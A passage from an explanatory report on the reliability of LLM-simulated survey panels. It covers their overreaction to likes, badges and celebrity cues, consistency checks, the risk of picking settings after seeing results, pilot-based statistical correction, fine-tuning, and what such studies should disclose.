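The increase was mostly in reposts and follows. The published coefficients imply that, with the celebrity's name, reposts were about 2.7 times as frequent and follows 5 times as frequent, while likes rose by 7%. A new follower may be interested in the celebrity rather than the news. The verified label appeared with the famous name, so the simulation can't separate their effects.

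Li and colleagues compared part of the simulation with a human field experiment that showed YouTube users more news. For each additional percentage point of news in the feed, the share of news in people's viewing rose by 1.36 points in the experiment, and the share of news in users' reactions rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points in the simulation. These results are close, but they concern the amount of news, not who appears to have posted it.

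Li and colleagues call the celebrity effect an untested prediction, and it is hard to tell from earlier results whether it is too large. Expert labels strongly influenced models in some experiments, but the digital twins responded to trusted news sources about as much as people did on average. A human experiment with the same posts and names would show whether the 53% is realistic.

### Which forecasts are most exposed

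Forecasts of what will go viral are probably the most vulnerable to over-responsiveness, because each simulated user who overreacts to a post's popularity makes it look more popular to the next. The Weibo-like feed built by Peng and colleagues had this feedback loop and no human audience for comparison.

A forecast can also look right because its errors cancel. Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, studied three hateful posts on Bluesky. At least 84% of the reposts came directly from the original post, not through a chain of other users. Even a simulation in which everyone passed the post on to their followers reached only 8% to 24% of the real number of reposters, probably because many people had found the posts through Bluesky's recommendations. If simulated users copied their friends too readily, the extra reposts could make up for the missing recommendations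 and produce the right total.

Tests of badges and endorsements are more directly exposed to the excess, because they measure the effect of the cue itself. The risk is greatest when a company compares a badge with something else, such as a price cut or a better photo. If the simulated respondents overweight badges, the results will favor the badge too often. Comparing two designs for the same badge is safer, because the excess should affect both about equally.

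Simulated respondents can also exaggerate the link between believing a false claim and being willing to share it. In the three surveys used by Choi and colleagues, the rank correlations between the two were 0.34 to 0.61 for people and 0.74 to 0.96 for simulated respondents. A simulated fact-checking campaign that changed beliefs might therefore appear to reduce sharing far more than a real one would. The effect of warning labels is hard to assess too. Labels increased the spread of hateful posts in Huang's simulations, but Huang didn't test this on people, and earlier human studies found that labels sometimes reduce sharing.

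Simulations are more useful for deciding what to test on people. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which groups of people discussed a decision. One experiment varied a trust cue by changing who had written a proposal. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. A researcher with twenty ideas and money for three experiments could use such predictions to make a shortlist, as long as they don't choose ideas by the size of the simulated effects.

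Tests of wording are less prone to this error. If both versions of a message have the same source and number of likes, the cues cancel out. In the example of the two posts, 65% of people and 65% of the panel would choose post A if the like counts were equal. The panel could still misjudge the wording itself, as the models did with question marks.

Using simulated respondents to pilot a questionnaire is safer still. They can reveal that a question is ambiguous or that none of the answer options fits a retired person, however much weight they give to likes. They don't get bored, so they are less likely to reveal that a questionnaire is too long.

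## Checking and correcting a simulated panel

A company can check a simulated panel without surveying anyone, but these checks can only reveal that the panel is unreliable. To measure how much the panel overreacts to a cue, the company needs human answers to the same questions. A few hundred answers are enough for a rough correction, but retraining a model usually takes far more.

### Other models, other prompts, more detail

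The easiest check is to run the panel again with another model or a reworded prompt. If a like count adds 20 points in one run and 3 in the other, at least one of the estimates is wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 play real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and answer its questions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the answers, and rewriting the list of demographic facts as a sentence changed about 9%. Asking the same question again changed only 1% to 3%.

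Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Tigre and Souto compared three older models' estimates of how warmly Americans feel towards the Democratic Party, on a scale from 0 to 100. All three correctly put Democrats first, independents second and Republicans last. But real Democrats gave an average of 73, and the models' figures for them were 55, 84 and 90. Models can also share an error. In the energy task, four out of five models gave peers too much weight, so their average did too.

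Using a more capable model does not reliably fix the problem either. Sonnet exaggerated the differences between demographic groups more than the smaller Haiku did. In the most extreme case that Chen and colleagues report, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers.

The evidence on adding detail to the prompt is mixed. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people in 252 ways. Fuller demographics made the simulated answers rank these people more accurately, although the correlation with their real scores never rose above 0.40. Yet the seven settings that best estimated how two attitudes were related used little or no demographic information. According to NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a guide for market researchers,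 prompting can add variety to a panel, but only variety that the researcher deliberately chose.

There is little evidence on how to correct for over-responsiveness to cues in particular. Step-by-step reasoning and examples of human play didn't eliminate the models' sensitivity to nudges in the basket game. Telling a panel that a computer assigned the like counts at random is sensible but untested.

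### Stable answers can still be wrong

Running a panel many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't reduce bias. If the panel's effect is 20 points and the human effect is 7, averaging a thousand runs will give a very precise estimate of 20 points, which is still 13 points too high.

Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested how closely stability and accuracy are related (*Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each time with a new human sample. They also generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They created the simulated respondents in one batch from a single prompt, one after another, or by first writing a diverse set of personas and then expanding it.

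| Respondents | Average pass rate on consistency checks between waves |
|---|---|
| Simulated, single batch | 0.59 |
| Simulated, one after another | 0.75 |
| Simulated, personas first | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was therefore about as consistent from week to week as human samples. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all simulated conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than consistency.

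Results for demographics and broad preferences were much the same each week, while those for product perceptions and relationships between variables were less stable. The effect of a cue is a relationship between variables, so a panel with stable averages may still give different estimates of the effect of likes from week to week.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the answer

A researcher could easily defend most of the settings Cummins tried. They differed in the model, its randomness or amount of reasoning, the demographic detail, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. The correlation between believing that people get what they deserve and preferring European Americans or African Americans was 0.26 among the 85 people, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations.

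Small changes in settings had large effects on the simulated correlation. With GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, full demographics and separate questions, it was 0.24, almost exactly right. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed it to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0. Some of this variation is sampling error, which is large with 85 people. When Cummins split the human sample in half, the two halves typically differed by 0.24. But sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a range as wide as −0.40 to 0.78.

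This freedom lets someone get the result they want without inventing any data. A firm that sells best-seller badges could try 50 settings, find one in which a badge adds 15 points, and publish that figure with an accurate description of the method. Readers could not tell that the firm had tried 49 other settings.

The problem also affects published research. Cummins repeated part of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, which had used GPT-3 to reproduce how answers in an American election survey relate to one another. The relationships in the original simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with those in the human data. Cummins tried 66 new settings, and among the 53 that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The setting that did best on this task had done rather badly on the two attitudes, so a setting that works well for one task may not work well for another.

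Choosing the setting that best matches some human data is reasonable, but the match needs to be tested on different people. Cummins picked the best setting using half of the 85 participants, and its error was 0.003 on that half and 0.38 on the other. The match carried over much better in the election survey of 500 people, where the chosen setting's correlation with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

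Cummins recommends that researchers choose the purpose, the human benchmark and the measure of success in advance. Cummins also recommends publishing a specification curve, which is a chart of the result under every reasonable setting.

### Subtracting the gap found in a pilot

Suppose that a simulated panel completes 10,000 tasks, each with a pair of posts, and a high like count has an effect of 21 points. The researchers draw 500 of these tasks at random and give them to 100 people, five each. On the pilot tasks, the effect is 20 points in the panel and 7 in people. The panel's excess is therefore 13 points, and subtracting it from the full result gives

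corrected effect = 21 − (20 − 7) = 21 − 13 = 8 points

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach statistical calibration in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. It removes the panel's bias on average, however large, if the pilot tasks are a random sample of all the tasks and the participants represent the target population.

The same sum can be written in another order:

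corrected effect = 7 + (21 − 20) = 8 points

The corrected figure is the human result plus one point, which is the difference between the panel's effect on all the tasks and its effect on the pilot tasks. The 9,500 extra simulated tasks contribute only that one point, so the precision depends mostly on the pilot. With 500 human choices, the human effect has a margin of error of about 6 points, and another million simulated tasks would hardly reduce it.

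Subtracting the whole gap can even make the estimate less precise than the pilot alone, because the panel's answers on the pilot tasks bring in randomness of their own. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that uses only part of the panel's information:

corrected effect = 7 + *λ* × (21 − 20)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the full correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the panel out. The best value depends on how well the panel predicts individual choices. It is roughly 2*A* − 1 for a very large panel and a choice between two options that are chosen equally often, where *A* is the share of pilot choices on which the panel and the participant agree. The table shows the approximate margins of error in the example.

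| Panel matches the person's choice | People only | Full correction | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.2 | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The full correction is more precise than the pilot alone only if the panel matches more than 75% of choices. That is a demanding standard, since when Clayton and colleagues repeated a task, people matched their own earlier choices only 77% of the time. None of the models in the six political experiments reached 70%.

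Gains in practice have been modest. In a study that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been. Another team started with 100 human answers and gained up to 14%.

Hullman and colleagues therefore ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the gap would do just as well with the human data alone. For a single cue, the researcher probably would. The pilot is still worth running because it shows that most of the panel's 21 points were excess.

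### Why a correction may not transfer

The company could make its estimates worse by reusing the 13-point correction for its next cue or product, although doing so would save more money. The digital twins that rated news articles overreacted to likes by about 0.85 points, but their response to a trusted source, the BBC, was 0.20 points, almost exactly the same as people's. Subtracting the excess for likes from the BBC's effect would change an almost perfect estimate to about −0.65, wrongly suggesting that the BBC's name lowers ratings.

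Scaling the effects down instead of subtracting would also fail. People's response to likes was about an eighth of the twins', and an eighth of 0.20 is less than 0.03.

The same cue can also have a different weight for another product. Relative to price, GPT-4o's answers gave an expert's recommendation about ten times as much weight for headphones as for a coffee machine. If people value the two recommendations about equally, a correction based on headphones would be far too large for the coffee machine. A correction can fail even within one survey. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which correcting the overall result reduced the error for non-Hispanic white respondents by 45% but increased the error for women by 59%.

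### Trust, correct or walk away

In September 2026, Tigre and Souto published a procedure for deciding whether to trust, correct or abandon a synthetic panel. It distinguishes between a panel that represents the wrong mix of people and one that represents the right people but gives the wrong answers for them. Reweighting can help correct the mix of people but can't fix wrong answers.

The cheaper checks come first:

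| Check | Continue | Caution | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size of the panel after reweighting it to match the customers | Over 10% of its actual size | 1–10% | Under 1% |
| Lowest correlation between different models' rankings of customer groups | Over 0.80 | 0.50–0.80 | Under 0.50 |
| Slope of human answers against simulated ones in each group | 0.5 to 1.5 | Outside that range | Opposite sign |

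If a company's customers are mostly older and rural but its panel is 10,000 mostly young city dwellers, reweighting gives a few simulated respondents nearly all the weight, and the panel's effective size may be only 100. Calculating the slope requires a human survey. A slope of 1 means that when simulated answers differ by a point, human answers differ by a point on average. Tigre and Souto give inconsistent advice about slopes that have the right sign but fall outside the range. Their summary table recommends caution or correction, as above, but elsewhere they advise against using the panel.

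The first two checks can end in walking away but never in trust, which always requires human answers. A correction requires still more: a list of everyone the company invited to the survey, a record of who responded, and the answers of those who did. A statistical model then predicts everyone's answer, using the simulated answer as one input, and the procedure averages the following over everyone invited:

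predicted answer + (1 ÷ chance of responding) × (actual answer − predicted answer)

The second part applies only to people who responded. If a quarter of older rural customers respond, each one counts four times, to represent themselves and three who didn't respond.

The checks were tested on existing data. When an older model, Falcon-40B, answered the 2016 American election survey, the slopes were between roughly 0 and 0.27, and the verdict was not to use its answers. Digital twins built on GPT-4.1 mini did much better at deciding whether to buy grocery products at given prices. Their slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93, and their overall purchase rate was 43.1%, compared with 44.1% for people. The verdict was to trust them. But when the target was high-income customers, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, so the same panel no longer qualified.

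To test the correction, Tigre and Souto hid some of the human answers in both datasets and tried to recover the full average. When the chance of an answer being hidden depended only on recorded facts, the correction was almost exactly right. When it depended on the answer itself, as happens when people who like a product are keener to fill in a survey about it, the corrected scores were 5 to 6 points off on a 100-point scale, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true average.

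Tigre and Souto later found that the correction term in an earlier version of the correction cancelled out algebraically. That version had appeared to remove 83% to over 99% of the error, but most of the reduction came from the human answers. Anyone who sells a corrected panel should have to show that it is more accurate than the human sample used to correct it.

The procedure is useful for averages such as a purchase rate, but it doesn't yet cover product rankings, willingness to pay or the effect of a cue. Its slope test also allows considerable exaggeration, since a panel that exactly doubled every difference between people would score 0.5 and just pass. Because the slope compares people with one another, a panel can pass without anyone checking how it reacts when a like count changes. The cutoffs are working defaults that the simulations didn't test.

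### Fine-tuning and digital twins

Developers with a large human dataset can try to improve the simulated respondents themselves, for example by putting much more information about each person into the prompt. In their 19 studies, Peng and colleagues compared digital twins with simpler personas on 164 outcomes, including ratings of news articles. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation measures how well the simulated answers distinguish one person from another.

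| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

With the 500 answers, the twins captured differences between people better than with 14 demographic facts, but were hardly more accurate. The twins' estimates of average outcomes were off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying ten people.

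Five distortions remained in the twins' answers. The answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes and followed demographic stereotypes too closely. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They leaned towards certain views, such as trusting other people and accepting hiring by algorithm, and they were too rational and well informed, for example about hidden fees. Even with all this personal detail, the twins also still responded too strongly to likes.

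The language model is only part of the reason the twins predict individual answers poorly. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 people's answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29, so even 500 earlier answers from a person are fairly weak predictors of how they will respond to something new. The twins did about as well on this measure as the statistical model did when trained on 180 people's answers, so they could be useful to a company that can't survey that many people.

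Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on human answers, has had mixed results. Brand and colleagues, cited by Tigre and Souto, found that it greatly reduced GPT-3.5's threefold overstatement of what people would pay for a laptop projector. Training on Upworthy's click records also made a small model far better at picking winning headlines. But Peng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' dataset did no better overall than the ordinary model. Twins built on Centaur, a model trained on data from many psychology experiments, did worse than twins built on GPT, possibly because Centaur is based on a weaker model.

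Fine-tuning seems to work best when the training data closely resemble the new task. Training on many human choices made with randomly assigned like counts might therefore reduce the excess response to likes, but none of these studies tried that.

### Ranking ideas and estimating effects

Researchers disagree about what a simulated panel is good enough for. Sarstedt (2024), in *Using large language models to generate silicon samples*, sees particular promise in the early stages of research, such as pretesting questions. Since models tend to exaggerate effects, Sarstedt would use them mainly to find out which of several options does best, rather than how much better it does.

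There is a good case for using a simulated panel to choose which options to test in a human study, since the human study can catch the panel's mistakes. The usual alternative, a small human pilot, is so noisy that it also leads to many wrong choices. And models have predicted the relative size of effects well in some large tests, including the one on 70 American survey experiments.

How much a simulation helps screen ideas depends on how researchers use it. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas work. A panel that found effects as readily as GPT-4 did in Cui and colleagues' replications of psychology experiments would pass 7 or 8 of the 10, but also about 65 of the other 90. Good ideas would still make up about 10% of the shortlist. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect should work better, but small effects remain difficult to judge. Researchers may also never notice when the panel rejects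 a good idea, because that idea may never be tested on people.

Ranking options is also riskier when only some of them carry a badge or an endorsement. Choosing which customers to target is similarly risky. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group with the strongest views in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploration, though they doubt that it always saves effort. They object to a different practice, in which researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks and then treat its answers to related questions as human data. For that to be safe, the model must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must not distort the quantity of interest. In a simple comparison of two versions of a cue, the distortion is

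excess = Cov(cue, error) ÷ Var(cue)

where the error is the simulated answer minus the human one. A panel can be right about most individual answers and still fail, if its few errors line up with the cue. In one simulation that they cite, labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate that was off by about 30%.

Over-responsiveness is this type of error, because the panel's answers are too favourable when the like count is high. A panel can therefore be accurate in general and still over-respond. Training data are also a concern. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a new one, so a panel can pass a test on published material and fail on a company's own product.

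Those who demand human validation of simulated effect sizes have a stronger case than their opponents. The best argument against them is that some populations, such as people in the past, cannot be surveyed. But this also means that nobody can check the simulated results for those populations, which is a reason to label them as speculation.

### What to disclose

Chen and colleagues and Cummins both give advice on reporting. Applied to popularity and trust cues, it suggests that a report on a simulated panel should include:

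- the exact model version, the dates, the full prompt, the settings and the number of runs
- every setting the researchers tried, the result under each, and which one they chose before seeing the results
- the share of refused or unusable answers, which reached 85% for one small model when Chen and colleagues asked it for probabilities
- the wording of each cue, its strong and weak versions, and the other attributes shown with it
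- who the human participants were, how many took part, and whether they saw the same tasks
- each cue's effect in people and in the panel, before and after any correction, with margins of error
- how the panel compares with a simple alternative, such as the most common answer among people with the same demographics
- the products, groups and countries that the human test covered

For the panel in the example, a short version might read:

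> Posts with 1,200 likes instead of 9 gained 21 percentage points in our simulated panel. On 500 of the same tasks, the gain was 20 points in the panel and 7 among 100 American adults. Our corrected estimate is 8 points, with a margin of error of 7. We chose the model and prompt before we saw the human answers. With twelve other prompts, the uncorrected gain ranged from 9 to 31 points. We have not tested other cues or other countries.
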